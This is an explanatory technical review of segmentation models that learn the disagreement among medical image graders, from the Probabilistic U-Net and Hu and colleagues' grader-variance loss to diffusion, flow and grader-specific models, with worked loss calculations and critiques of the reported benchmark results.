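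Hu and colleagues' new step was to treat the variance among graders as the correct value for a segmentation model's data uncertainty, and to add a loss for it. They wrote that they could find no earlier work that exploited the differences between graders, which is somewhat too broad. Jungo, Meier and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effect of Inter-observer Variability for a Reliable Estimation of Uncertainty*, had already studied how those differences affect uncertainty estimates in medical segmentation, and the model that Hu and colleagues built on already learned from each grader's separate mask.

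### The Probabilistic U-Net

The starting point was the Probabilistic U-Net, published by Kohl and colleagues in 2018. A U-Net is a standard segmentation network that shrinks an image in stages to gather context, then enlarges it to label every pixel. On its own, it gives one set of pixel labels, called a mask, per image. Kohl and colleagues added a hidden variable $z$, a list of six random numbers that determines which plausible mask the model produces.

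The model draws a mask in four steps:

1. A separate network, the prior network, takes the image and outputs a mean and a variance for each of the six numbers.
2. The model draws $z$ at random from the bell curves with those means and variances.
3. It copies $z$ to every pixel position and attaches it to the U-Net's last layer of features.
4. Three small layers, which treat each pixel separately, turn the result into a probability for each pixel.

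Every pixel receives the same $z$, so changing $z$ can make a whole nodule appear or disappear. To produce another mask, the model only redraws $z$ and repeats the last two steps, so extra samples take little extra compute. When Kohl and colleagues instead fed $z$ in at the start of the U-Net, the samples matched the graders less well.

Training uses a third network, the posterior network, which receives the image together with one grader's mask and outputs its own bell curves for $z$. At each step, the training procedure picks an image and one of its graders at random, draws $z$ from the posterior network's curves, and compares the prediction with that grader's mask. The loss is

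$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q(z\mid x,y)}\big[-\log P(y\mid x,z)\big] + \beta\cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(Q(z\mid x,y)\,\|\,P(z\mid x)\big),$$

where $x$ is the image, $y$ the grader's mask, $Q$ the posterior network's distribution and $P(z\mid x)$ the prior network's. The first term is the cross-entropy summed over the pixels, which is low if $z$ contains enough information to redraw the mask. The second is the gap between the two distributions, multiplied by a weight $\beta$. It pulls the prior towards the values of $z$ that the graders' masks produce. A new image comes without a grader's mask, so the model has to draw $z$ from the prior.

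For the 100-pixel nodule that two graders mark in full and two leave blank, a model that ignores $z$ has a whole-mask loss of 69.3, as does any model that treats pixels as independent. If $z$ determines which mask the model draws, the cross-entropy falls almost to zero, but the loss includes a penalty for the gap between the posterior, which depends on the mask, and the prior, which has to cover both masks. For two equally likely masks, that gap averages at least $\log 2$, or 0.69. With $\beta = 1$, as in Kohl and colleagues' model, the total loss can therefore fall from 69.3 to a little above 0.69, so training strongly favours using $z$.

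Whether using $z$ lowers the loss depends on $\beta$. Suppose half the graders mark all of a region of $n$ pixels and the other half mark none of it. Ignoring $z$ adds $0.69n$ to the loss and using it adds at least $0.69\beta$, so using $z$ helps only if the region has more than $\beta$ pixels.

The Probabilistic U-Net learned a little about where graders disagree. Kohl and colleagues tested whether it could identify the lung images on which at least one of four radiologists saw no lesion. They drew 16 masks per image from the model, counted how many contained a lesion, and chose the best cut-off on separate validation images. The resulting predictions were 73.6% accurate, compared with 68.0% for always predicting disagreement, since all four radiologists marked the lesion in only 638 of the 1,992 test images. Kohl and colleagues also noticed that the model was sometimes too uncertain about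 whether a lesion was present when all four radiologists agreed that it was.

Developers still use this design. For example, *A Probabilistic Segment Anything Model for Ambiguity-Aware Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) describes adding a prior and a posterior network to Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model.

### What Hu and colleagues added

The Probabilistic U-Net's only source of randomness is $z$. To estimate model uncertainty separately, Hu and colleagues added variational dropout after the U-Net's last convolutional layer. This adds random noise to the layer's weights $w$ on every run, and training adjusts the amount of noise. Training also penalizes the distribution of weights for moving too far from a preset one. They divide this penalty by the number of training images, so it matters less as the dataset grows. With enough data, the noise can shrink to zero, as model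 uncertainty should.

The other addition is the loss for grader disagreement. At each pixel, let $p_g$ be the graders' mean label and $p_m$ the model's prediction averaged over draws of $z$ and $w$. The new term is the cross-entropy between them,

$$-\gamma\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[p_g\log p_m + (1-p_g)\log(1-p_m)\big],$$

where $N$ is the number of training images and $\gamma$ is 100 for both datasets. The paper gives no results for other weights, so nobody can tell from it how sensitive the method is to this choice.

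Hu and colleagues first tried losses on the variances, which worked poorly, so they matched the means instead. For yes/no labels, the mean determines the total variance. Matching means has another advantage, which they don't mention. The variance among a few graders is, on average, smaller than the variance among all graders. If half of all radiologists would say yes at a pixel, the true variance is 0.25, but the average variance among four randomly chosen radiologists is only three-quarters of that, or 0.1875. With three graders, it is two-thirds. A model trained on these variances would learn the smaller number, while the four-grader means still average 0.5.

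For the new term, Hu and colleagues draw $z$ from the prior network, because the model also does this when it segments a new image. The rest of the loss uses the posterior. The term can therefore correct a fault like the one Kohl and colleagues noticed. If all four radiologists mark a nodule but a tenth of the model's samples leave it out, $p_m$ is 0.9 where $p_g$ is 1, and the term trains the prior to produce fewer blank masks.

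The term applies to the average of the model's predictions, so it doesn't penalise crisp masks. A model that draws the full nodule half the time and nothing otherwise has an average of 0.5, which matches a two-two split among the graders. But the average needs several draws. Kassapis and colleagues use a similar term, which pulls the average of their model's sampled masks towards a predicted mean, and they tested it with different numbers of draws. On the lung scans, the GED was 0.644 with one draw, 0.278 with five and 0.264 with 20. The single-draw model produced almost no variety, because the average of one mask is just that mask. Hu and colleagues don't report how many draws they averaged during training, which makes their results harder to reproduce.

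### Better masks on the lungs, no clear gain on the prostate

The lung data consisted of 15,096 patches of 128 × 128 pixels, each with four masks. The prostate data came from 48 MRI images with outlines of the peripheral zone, the outer part of the gland. Hu and colleagues discarded the four images that didn't have all three graders' outlines and cut the rest into 614 patches. They used 70% of each dataset for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, so the prostate test set had only about 92 patches. They don't say whether they kept all patches from one patient in the same set. Neighbouring slices of one nodule look very similar, so splitting them between the training and test sets would make all the scores look better than they should.

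Hu and colleagues compared their method with a re-implementation of the Probabilistic U-Net and with the method of Kendall and Gal (2017), from *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* Kendall and Gal's network outputs a logit and a noise level for each pixel. It repeatedly adds random noise of that size to the logit and converts each result into a probability. The loss compares the average of these probabilities with the label. The method estimates model uncertainty with dropout. Kendall and Gal presented learning data uncertainty without "uncertainty labels" as an advantage of their approach, whereas Hu and colleagues train on such labels.

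The noise is independent from pixel to pixel, so the method cannot include a whole nodule in one sample and leave it out of another. Bhat, Pluim and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of latent space distribution on the segmentation of images*, attribute its unrealistic samples to this. The table gives the GED (lower is better), calculated from 50 samples per image and averaged over five random seeds.

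| Method | Lung | Prostate |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall and Gal | 0.553 ± 0.010 | 0.571 ± 0.028 |
| Probabilistic U-Net | 0.346 ± 0.038 | 0.382 ± 0.017 |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.267 ± 0.012 | 0.373 ± 0.021 |

On the lungs, the GED is 23% lower than the Probabilistic U-Net's, a difference much larger than the variation between seeds. On the prostate, the difference is 0.009, about half the variation between seeds, so the paper provides no real evidence of an improvement.

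The lung improvement is also less certain than it looks, because the baseline seems weak. Different groups have reported quite different scores for the Probabilistic U-Net on the lung scans. One score came from Baumgartner and colleagues, who compared the Probabilistic U-Net with their own model, *PHiSeg* (2019).

| Who reported the score | Samples | GED |
|---|---|---|
| Kohl and colleagues, original model | 16 | 0.287 |
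| Kassapis and colleagues, quoting a re-implementation | 16 | 0.320 ± 0.030 |
| *PHiSeg* | 100 | 0.252 |
| Hu and colleagues, re-implementation | 50 | 0.346 ± 0.038 |

The re-implementation scored worse with 50 samples than the original did with 16, although more samples should lower the score. The formula that fits the original model's scores, 0.25 + 0.56/n for n samples, gives 0.261 at 50 samples, slightly better than the 0.267 of Hu and colleagues' new model. The test images weren't the same, so this doesn't show that the original model was as good. But the new model's 0.079 improvement over the re-implementation probably overstates how much its additions improve on a well-trained Probabilistic U-Net.

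The training settings may explain some of this. Hu and colleagues used the same settings for every model on a dataset, and report a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for the lung dataset. Kohl and colleagues started at $10^{-4}$ and lowered the rate to $10^{-6}$ in stages. A rate that suits a model with an extra loss term weighted by 100 might be too low for a model without one.

### A correlation can't show calibration

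For the uncertainty itself, Hu and colleagues compared the predicted map of data uncertainty with the true map, meaning the variance among the graders at each pixel. Their score is the normalised cross-correlation. For two maps $a$ and $b$ with $n$ pixels, means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$, it is

$$\frac{1}{n\,\sigma_a\sigma_b}\sum_{\text{pixels}}(a-\mu_a)(b-\mu_b),$$

which is the ordinary correlation coefficient. A score of 1 is perfect. They averaged it over the test images and three seeds:

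| Method | Lung | Prostate |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall and Gal | 0.597 ± 0.006 | 0.299 ± 0.011 |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.669 ± 0.011 | 0.345 ± 0.005 |

The improvement appears in both organs, at 0.072 on the lungs and 0.046 on the prostate. But a correlation of 0.669 explains only about 45% of the pixel-to-pixel variation in disagreement, and a correlation of 0.345 explains about 12%.

The correlation doesn't depend on the maps' scale, because the formula subtracts each map's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose four radiologists' labels have a variance of 0.25 in the middle of a patch, 0.1875 in the rim and 0 elsewhere. A model that predicts 0.025, 0.01875 and 0 gets a perfect score, even though it underestimates the disagreement by a factor of ten. Hu and colleagues chose this score because Kendall and Gal's method tended to underestimate the uncertainty, and they wanted to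 compare the shapes of the maps fairly.

But a score that ignores scale can't support their claim that the estimates are "automatically calibrated to the training set". The only evidence on scale is a visual comparison of a few example maps, in which theirs look closer to the graders' maps. They could have checked scale simply by reporting the average difference between the predicted and true variances, or by plotting the graders' mean label against the predicted probability. A pixel-wise check is appropriate here because the claim is about individual pixels, although Monteiro and colleagues argue that pixel-wise calibration measures don't suit segmentation because they ignore how pixels vary together.

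The table also doesn't show whether the new loss caused the higher correlation. Kendall and Gal's method has no hidden variable, uses a different type of dropout and has no loss on the graders' mean, and any of these differences from Hu and colleagues' method could account for the result. Hu and colleagues note that the Probabilistic U-Net's samples could be used to estimate data uncertainty, but they don't report the correlation for that estimate. They also don't test their own model without the new loss.

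The GED results suggest that the hidden variable accounts for most of the improvement. GED falls by 0.286 on the lungs and 0.198 on the prostate between Kendall and Gal's method and the new model, and the plain Probabilistic U-Net already achieves 72% and 95% of these reductions. The same could be true of the correlations. Some support comes from Bhat and colleagues, who trained several models on masks from increasing numbers of graders. Extra graders improved the GED of the models with a hidden variable but made little difference to dropout models and ensembles.

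The evidence for the model-uncertainty maps is even weaker. Hu and colleagues argue that their maps are more sensible than Kendall and Gal's because theirs highlight the centre of the image, where unfamiliar objects usually appear, while Kendall and Gal's highlight the borders. They had no true map of model uncertainty to compare with, and they list better estimates of it as future work.

### The loss fixes the total, not the data uncertainty

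Matching the graders' mean label fixes only the total variance, but Hu and colleagues set out to match the data uncertainty. The two can differ greatly under their formula, because it holds the hidden variable $z$ fixed along with the weights $w$, so variation across $z$ counts as model uncertainty. For example, at a pixel where the graders split evenly, a model that has learned to reproduce each grader's crisp mask outputs 0.99 for half of the values of $z$ and 0.01 for the other half. Its data uncertainty is only about 0.01, and its model uncertainty is 0.24. The formula therefore labels 96% of the graders' disagreement as model uncertainty, although the model has learned the disagreement almost perfectly.

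So the better the samples are, the worse the formula's data uncertainty matches the graders' variance. Counting variation in $z$ as model uncertainty also conflicts with the paper's statement that the original Probabilistic U-Net has no mechanism for model uncertainty, because $z$ varies in that model too.

Whether the formula counts disagreement as data uncertainty or model uncertainty can depend on $\beta$, which Hu and colleagues set to 1 for the lungs and 100 for the prostate. By the calculation above, a prostate model gains nothing from encoding in $z$ a disputed region smaller than 100 pixels, so it would output fractional probabilities there, and the formula would count them as data uncertainty. A lung model would encode a region of the same size in $z$, and the formula would count most of the same kind of disagreement as model uncertainty.

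In the example images, the predicted data uncertainty was fairly close in scale to the graders' variance, so either the samples were blurry in the disputed regions or Hu and colleagues computed the maps differently from what the formula implies. An alternative is to average over $z$ first and treat only the weights as parameters. The crisp model then averages 0.5 for any fixed weights, so all of its 0.25 variance is data uncertainty, as it should be.

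With that change, the method does roughly what its developers intended. The data uncertainty then differs from the total only because of the dropout noise, which affects a single layer. If the noise moved the average between 0.45 and 0.55, the model uncertainty would be 0.0025 and the data uncertainty 0.2475, or 99% of the graders' variance. A developer who uses this method should therefore count $z$ as part of the data uncertainty.

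Kendall and Gal's method has a similar problem, which may be one reason its estimates were too low. Its loss also depends on an average over draws. At a pixel with a logit of 0, the average probability is 0.5 at any noise level, so an even split among the graders doesn't determine how much noise the network should learn.

### Does the method need every plausible annotation?

Kassapis and colleagues object that the method requires "a priori knowledge of all the modes in the data distribution", meaning every distinct plausible mask, which real datasets seldom provide. If they were right, the method could be used on very few datasets.

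Four graders will often miss a minority opinion, but these errors partly cancel over many similar images, as they do with histograms of ratings. A network can therefore still learn the right probability from the whole dataset, so the loss doesn't strictly need more graders per image.

Kassapis and colleagues rely on the same effect. They train their model on randomly drawn pairs of an image and one annotation, and they argue that a lung patch can have more plausible outlines than its four annotations show, because similar patches elsewhere in the dataset have others. Their model's target mean is also learned with cross-entropy, but a separate network estimates it, whereas Hu and colleagues compute it from each image's annotations, which they put in the same training batch.

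The objection is stronger in practice because a large network can memorise the four-grader mean of each training image instead of learning from similar images, and a weight of 100 on the new term could encourage that. Bhat and colleagues found that every version of the Probabilistic U-Net they tried did poorly when trained on one grader's annotations and tested against all the graders' annotations. Hu and colleagues' definition of data uncertainty also requires several annotations, since the variance of a single label is always zero. A developer doesn't need a complete set of plausible masks, but probably does need at least two graders for a good share of the images.

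## How can a model learn the full distribution of annotations?

A model can learn the full distribution of annotations if its loss is computed on many sampled masks together. Cross-entropy computed on each mask separately is lowest when every sample equals the graders' average, so the samples become identical. Methods that avoid this either average the samples before computing the loss or compare a set of samples with the set of graders' masks. On the lung scans, averaging first cut one model's GED from 0.639 to 0.264. These methods matter much less where graders see the same object and draw its edge slightly differently.

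### Where the loss takes the average

Two graders mark the 100-pixel nodule in full and two leave it blank. A good model gives every pixel a probability of 0.99 in half of its samples and 0.01 in the other half, so each sample is a nearly full or nearly blank mask.

Suppose training applies cross-entropy to each sample. The model draws samples without access to the grader's mask, so a sample matches the grader only half of the time. The loss is 0.01 per pixel for a match and 4.61 for a mismatch, which averages 2.31 per pixel, or 230.8 over the whole nodule. A model that outputs 0.5 at every pixel in every sample has a lower loss of 0.69 per pixel, or 69.3 over the nodule, so training removes the variety among samples.

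By Jensen's inequality, the same happens whatever the graders drew. Let $q$ be the probability that one sample gives to the grader's label at a pixel. Since $-\log$ is convex,

$$-\log \mathbb{E}[q] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[-\log q],$$

and the two sides are equal only if $q$ is the same in every sample. The right side is the average loss of the separate samples, so variety among the samples only adds to it, as variety among a model's separate runs did at a single pixel.

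The table gives the loss on the nodule for three models, with the average taken in three different places. The third model draws only the left half of the nodule in half of its samples and only the right half in the others, though no grader drew either half alone.

| Model | Loss on each sample | Loss on averaged pixel probabilities | Loss on averaged whole-mask probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 at every pixel, every time | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.3 |
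| Nearly full or nearly blank | 230.8 | 69.3 | 1.7 |
| Nearly full left half or right half | 230.8 | 69.3 | 230.8 |

Averaging the pixel probabilities before computing the loss gives all three models the same loss. The samples can differ, but the loss is no lower for the graders' masks than for the two halves.

To tell these models apart, the loss must first multiply the pixel probabilities within each sample, which gives the probability of the grader's whole mask, and then average over the samples. A nearly full sample gives the full mask a probability of $0.99^{100}$, or 0.37. Half of the samples are nearly full, so the average is 0.18 and the loss is 1.7.

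The Probabilistic U-Net applies cross-entropy to single samples, but during training it uses one grader's mask to draw its hidden variable, so each sample has to match only that mask.

### Calibrated adversarial refinement

Kassapis and colleagues average the pixel probabilities and use a second loss to make the masks realistic. Their method has four parts:

1. A calibration network learns the probability of each class at each pixel with ordinary cross-entropy. Its weights then stay fixed.
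2. A refinement network takes the image, these probabilities and a short list of random numbers, and outputs a mask. New random numbers give a new mask.
3. A discriminator network sees an image with a mask and tries to tell whether the mask came from a grader or from the refinement network. The refinement network trains to fool it, which rewards crisp, complete outlines.
4. A calibration loss averages 20 masks for the same image and penalises the KL divergence between this average and the calibration network's probabilities.

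Networks trained with only a discriminator often ignore the random numbers and produce one plausible answer, although in theory the discriminator would be enough, because it could detect a model that drew too few blank masks for a certain kind of image. Kassapis and colleagues showed this on a toy problem in which some inputs had two possible outputs. Without the calibration loss, the model tended to stop producing one output or switch back and forth between the two during training, especially when one was much more common.

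Other researchers had added cross-entropy on each sample to stabilise adversarial training. Kassapis and colleagues used that method, with the same networks, as their control. They tested both versions on the lung scans and on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs. In the Cityscapes test, five classes switched at random to a second label. For example, a car became "car2" with probability 6/17. All the scores come from 16 samples.

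| Loss for the refinement network | Lung GED | Lung Hungarian-matched IoU | Cityscapes GED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on each sample | 0.639 | 0.477 | 0.632 |
| Calibration loss on the average | 0.264 | 0.592 | 0.164 |
| Calibration loss, true probabilities supplied | not tested | not tested | 0.038 |

Models trained with cross-entropy on each sample drew essentially the same mask every time on both datasets. Only the loss differs between the first two rows, so this is good evidence that the collapse was caused by where the loss takes the average.

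Replacing the random numbers with a hidden variable like the Probabilistic U-Net's did not prevent the collapse. The lung GED was between 0.577 and 0.609 at three strengths of that variable's usual penalty, and 0.272 when the calibration loss replaced the penalty.

In the bottom row, the refinement network received the true switching probabilities instead of the calibration network's estimates, and the GED fell from 0.164 to 0.038. Even a perfect model would score somewhat above zero with 16 samples, so most of the remaining error on Cityscapes probably came from the calibration network. Its probabilities were off by 1.6 percentage points on average for the switched classes, and by about 6 points for the worst, "car2". The refinement network copies these errors because its loss ties it to the calibration network, not to the graders.

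An advantage of this design is that the calibration network can be added to an existing segmentation model. For Cityscapes, Kassapis and colleagues left a published model unchanged and trained only small networks on its output. But the calibration loss constrains only the average at each pixel. Only the discriminator constrains how labels combine across pixels, and adversarial training doesn't provide a probability for a given mask that a developer could check.

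### A Gaussian over all the pixel scores

The stochastic segmentation network of Monteiro and colleagues uses the loss on the averaged whole-mask probability. Instead of one fixed score per pixel, the network outputs a joint Gaussian distribution over the scores of all pixels, and each draw gives a full map of scores.

The problem is the size of the covariance matrix, which records how each score varies with every other. A 128 × 128 image with two classes has 32,768 scores, so the full matrix has over a billion entries. Monteiro and colleagues instead build each draw from a few shared random numbers:

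$$\eta = \mu + Pa + \sqrt{D}\,b.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean score map, $a$ is a list of 10 random numbers that all pixels share, $P$ sets how strongly each pixel responds to each of the 10, and $\sqrt{D}\,b$ is separate noise for each pixel. The network has to output only about 393,000 numbers, which takes one pass. Drawing extra samples after that takes almost no compute.

One random number $a$, shared by all pixels, is enough for the 100-pixel nodule. If the mean score is 0 and every pixel's score is $100a$, a positive $a$ gives a full mask and a negative $a$ a blank one, each half of the time. Raising the mean score to 67 makes the mask full about 75% of the time. One number is also enough when each mask covers either the left half or the right half, with scores of $100a$ on the left and $-100a$ on the right.

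These large numbers make training unstable. A perfectly crisp mask requires an infinite response. In the 21-pixel test, the covariance grew until the computation overflowed. Monteiro and colleagues dealt with this by training the mean first and stopping early.

On the lung scans, they trained several models on all four radiologists' masks and drew 100 samples per image. The last column below follows from the GED formula, the other two columns, and the variety among the radiologists' own masks, which was 0.399.

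| Model | GED | Variety among samples | Average distance from sample to grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary U-Net | 0.607 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Gaussian with separate noise only | 0.622 | 0.007 | 0.51 |
| Probabilistic U-Net | 0.252 | 0.469 | 0.56 |
| PHiSeg | 0.224 | 0.496 | 0.56 |
| Gaussian with shared random numbers | 0.225 | 0.609 | 0.62 |

The version with separate noise for each pixel collapsed, as expected. If each pixel's noise is independent, the average probability of a whole mask is the product of the pixels' average probabilities, so the noise can't improve the fit.

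The full model ties with PHiSeg on GED, but the tie is slightly worrying because the model's samples are further from the radiologists' masks and match PHiSeg's score only by being more varied. The radiologists' own variety score of 0.399 probably includes comparisons of each radiologist with themselves. Without those it would be about 0.53, still below the model's 0.609, so the model probably exaggerates the disagreement. However, its single best guess overlapped much better with the radiologists' non-blank masks, with a Dice score of 68.5% against 50.6% for the Probabilistic U-Net.

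With only one set of annotations for training, its GED was 0.365, compared with 0.456 for PHiSeg and 0.516 for the Probabilistic U-Net.

A Gaussian with few shared values can't represent every kind of disagreement. In *Flow Stochastic Segmentation Networks*, De Sousa Ribeiro, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of limiting the number of shared values, called the rank. Converting scores into probabilities raises the rank of the covariance, which helps, but they proved that the effective rank grows more slowly than the rank the developer chooses. Effective rank counts directions of variation according to how much of the variation each carries. Two equally important directions give 2, while two that carry 90% and 10% of the variation give about 1.4. Doubling the shared values from 10 to 20 therefore less than doubles the effective rank.

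The Gaussian shape also limits the model, however many shared numbers it uses. Suppose a scan has three suspicious spots, and each grader marks exactly one of them, with each spot equally popular. The model would have to draw three scores with exactly one positive every time, but three Gaussian scores can't be negatively correlated enough for that. With the strongest equal negative correlation possible, about 14% of the samples would mark two spots and another 14% would mark none.

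### Comparing sets of masks

*PULASki* (Chatterjee, Gaidzik and colleagues, 2023) keeps the Probabilistic U-Net but replaces its cross-entropy term, which learns from one grader's mask at a time. For each image, PULASki draws as many predictions as there are graders' masks, then measures the distance between the two sets.

They tried three distances. The Sinkhorn divergence is based on the least total movement needed to turn one set into the other. The Hausdorff divergence is related to it, but takes less computation and is more sensitive to edges. The Fréchet Inception distance compares the means and covariances of features from a network trained on photographs.

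For the 100-pixel nodule, the Sinkhorn divergence can treat each mask as a point, with half the squared difference between two masks as the distance between them. A set of two full and two blank predictions then has a divergence of 0 from the graders' masks. Four predictions of 0.5 everywhere have a divergence of 12.5, because each must be moved to a full or a blank mask. Using this divergence as the loss therefore favors varied predictions where the graders differ.

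Chatterjee and colleagues tested the method on brain MRI scans with multiple sclerosis lesions that seven experts had outlined, and on scans of blood vessels in the brain. The vessel scans had no expert masks, so they generated ten "plausible" masks per scan by randomly varying a filter's settings. With the Hausdorff divergence, the average GED was 46% lower than the Probabilistic U-Net's on 2D slices of the lesion scans and 33% lower on 3D blocks. On the vessel scans, it was 56% lower in 2D and 51% lower in 3D.

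They also measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 when all masks are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The table covers only the voxels marked in at least one mask.

| Source of the masks | Lesions, 2D | Lesions, 3D | Vessels, 2D | Vessels, 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (lesions) or filter (vessels) | 27.6 | 27.6 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| PULASki with Hausdorff divergence | 25.5 | 49.0 | 31.3 | 50.6 |
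| Dropout | 46.7 | 55.5 | 58.7 | 62.1 |
| Probabilistic U-Net | 57.9 | 58.4 | 63.1 | 62.7 |
| Stochastic segmentation network | 100 | not tested | 100 | not tested |

On lesion slices, PULASki's samples disagreed with each other about as much as the experts did, but in 3D they agreed far too much. The choice of distance also matters, since training on the lesions failed to converge with the Fréchet distance in 2D and with the Sinkhorn divergence in 3D.

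The comparison probably overstates PULASki's advantage. The argument for the method is that cross-entropy works badly for rare structures, but Chatterjee and colleagues trained the baseline Probabilistic U-Net with a focal Tversky loss instead. That loss is related to soft Dice, which pushes uncertain pixels to 0 or 1, and this may explain why the baseline's samples varied so little. The test sets were also small, with only four vessel scans.

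The stochastic segmentation network collapsed completely on the lesion scans even though it had worked on the lung scans, so a method that succeeds on one dataset may fail on another. Chatterjee and colleagues blame its lack of a regularising penalty and its cross-entropy-style loss, which suits these scans poorly because lesions fill only 0.13% of them. They also built it on a different underlying network from the other models, so the cause isn't certain.

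PULASki needs several masks per image. With only one, it compares a single prediction with that mask and becomes a Probabilistic U-Net with an unusual loss.

### Diffusion and flow models

Since about 2023, much of the work on sampling masks has used diffusion models. Training adds random noise to one grader's mask and teaches a network to recover the mask from the noisy version and the image. To draw a new mask, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps.

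This training also compares one prediction with one grader at a time, but the samples don't collapse. When the noise is heavy, the best prediction is the graders' average. As the noise clears, the partly formed mask matches fewer of the graders' outlines, and the best prediction is the average of those that still match, until only one does.

The repeated steps make sampling slow. In Chatterjee and colleagues' tests, a diffusion model called CIMD took more than 10 hours per lesion scan with its standard 1,000 steps, while PULASki took about 10 seconds. CIMD scored a GED of 0.47, the same as simple dropout.

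Flow models learn a more direct path from noise to mask than diffusion models do, so they need fewer steps. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues use one to remove the rank limit, so the developer doesn't have to choose a rank. A large network produces an independent Gaussian for each pixel's score, and a small flow network turns each draw into a coherent mask. Most of the computation is in the large network, so sampling takes little compute. *Latent-to-Latent Flow for Volumetric Stochastic Segmentation* (2026) describes this approach as strong in 2D and far more efficient than diffusion, and runs its own flow on compressed 3D scans.

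*Ambiguity-aware Truncated Flow Matching for Ambiguous Medical Image Segmentation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces ATFM, a model that draws samples from a correlated Gaussian like Monteiro and colleagues' and refines them with a flow. The paper gives the widest comparison on the lung scans. Its scores below use 32 samples per image. CCDM is a diffusion model from 2023.

| Model | GED | Hungarian-matched IoU |
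|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic U-Net (2018) | 0.303 | 0.548 |
| PHiSeg (2019) | 0.247 | 0.595 |
| Stochastic segmentation network (2020) | 0.243 | 0.550 |
| CCDM (2023) | 0.194 | 0.631 |
| ATFM (2025) | 0.188 | 0.667 |

The drop in GED from the older models to CCDM and ATFM is too large to be noise. ATFM beats CCDM on GED by only 0.006, which is less than half the 0.015 change in Kassapis and colleagues' score when they used a different random split. ATFM's lead on matched IoU is clearer.

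Li and colleagues claim a GED improvement of up to 12%, based on scores with 100 samples (0.162 against 0.183). Those scores are doubtful. The 100-sample figures for the three older models are identical to those Monteiro and colleagues reported on their own random split, so the comparison probably mixes test sets. ATFM's own GED also falls by 0.026 between 32 and 100 samples. GED usually falls with more samples because samples are compared with themselves, but this can explain a fall of at most 0.021, even if no two masks overlapped. The improvement of about 3% with 32 samples is more reliable.

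Models that sample each slice separately can do much worse on whole volumes. *Volumetric Directional Diffusion* reports that CCDM's best-match Dice score on the lung scans was 0.746 when judged slice by slice and 0.253 when judged in 3D. The same paper's own model starts from an ordinary network's mask and uses diffusion only to vary it, mainly around the edge. On 3D lung scans, with 16 samples for each model that can sample, its results were:

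| Model | GED |
|---|---|
| The paper's own model | 0.208 |
| Ordinary 3D network (nnU-Net) | 0.474 |
| DiffOSeg (diffusion on slices) | 0.480 |
| 3D Probabilistic U-Net | 0.547 |
| CCDM (diffusion on slices) | 0.699 |

An ordinary network that predicts one fixed mask per image outperformed three models designed to represent disagreement. Variety among a model's sampled masks is useful only if the masks themselves are good.

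A large pretrained network can help with that. *A Probabilistic Segment Anything Model for Ambiguity-Aware Medical Image Segmentation* added a hidden variable to Segment Anything and compared the result with three other models on lung slices:

| Model | GED | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net with dropout | 0.516 | 0.388 |
| Segment Anything with dropout | 0.503 | 0.515 |
| Probabilistic U-Net | 0.335 | 0.556 |
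| Segment Anything with a hidden variable | 0.291 | 0.785 |

Most of the improvement in GED comes from the hidden variable. Switching from a U-Net to Segment Anything made little difference to GED among the dropout models, but it improved overlap. Segment Anything also receives a box around the nodule, so it doesn't have to find the nodule. The paper doesn't report the number of samples, so these scores can't be compared with other papers' scores.

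### Models that name the grader

The models above treat the graders as interchangeable. If a dataset records who drew each mask, a model can instead learn each grader's habits and predict, for example, the mask that the second radiologist would draw for a given image.

*Disentangling Preference and Ambiguity for Controllable Medical Lesion Segmentation* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProSeg, a model with two hidden variables, one for the grader's preferences and one for the ambiguity of the image. The user can fix the grader and redraw the image variable to get several masks in that grader's style, or redraw both to get masks in styles from across the panel.

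The lung results of Liu and colleagues are weak evidence about real graders, because the LIDC-IDRI files don't identify graders consistently. Liu and colleagues ranked the four masks for each image by area and assigned them in that order to four "virtual" graders, so one virtual grader always has the smallest mask. A model can easily learn this rule, which no radiologist follows.

The better test uses MRI scans of 120 patients with cancer of the upper throat, each outlined by the same four radiologists. For 20 test patients, the table shows the GED and the average Dice score when a model imitates a specific radiologist. D-Persona is an earlier model that first learns the variety of outlines, then learns to imitate each radiologist.

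| Model | GED | Dice with the named radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic U-Net | 0.361 | cannot name a radiologist |
| D-Persona, first stage | 0.213 | cannot name a radiologist |
| D-Persona, second stage | 0.287 | 81.0% |
| ProSeg, radiologist specified | 0.227 | 82.1% |
| ProSeg, radiologist drawn at random | 0.218 | cannot name a radiologist |

Four separate U-Nets, each trained on one radiologist's masks, averaged 78.7% when scored against that radiologist. ProSeg scored 3.4 points higher, probably because it learns from all four radiologists' masks at once. However, ProSeg didn't beat the first stage of D-Persona on GED. Its masks were closer to the radiologists' (an average distance of 0.348 against 0.365) but less varied.

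Liu and colleagues also removed each hidden variable in turn. The GED was 0.364 with neither, 0.309 with only the grader variable, 0.257 with only the image variable and 0.227 with both. So image ambiguity mattered more than who drew the mask, but using the graders' identities also helps when they are known.

### When an ordinary network is enough

Zepf and colleagues compared an ordinary U-Net with a Probabilistic U-Net, a stochastic segmentation network and a set of six networks that each imitated one person. The three alternatives did not improve on the ordinary U-Net for prostate images that six people had outlined almost identically. The researchers treated the differences between those outlines as small drawing errors around one true outline.

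The U-Net's probabilities matched the graders' map of uncertainty about as closely as the stochastic segmentation network did, without its compute-intensive sampling during training. The Probabilistic U-Net and the six networks seemed to exaggerate the disagreement, even with 1,000 samples.

This is a small test, with seven images and no GED. It also compares maps of pixel-by-pixel uncertainty, which cross-entropy trains an ordinary network to get right, so it can't show that the U-Net would give the correct range of prostate sizes.

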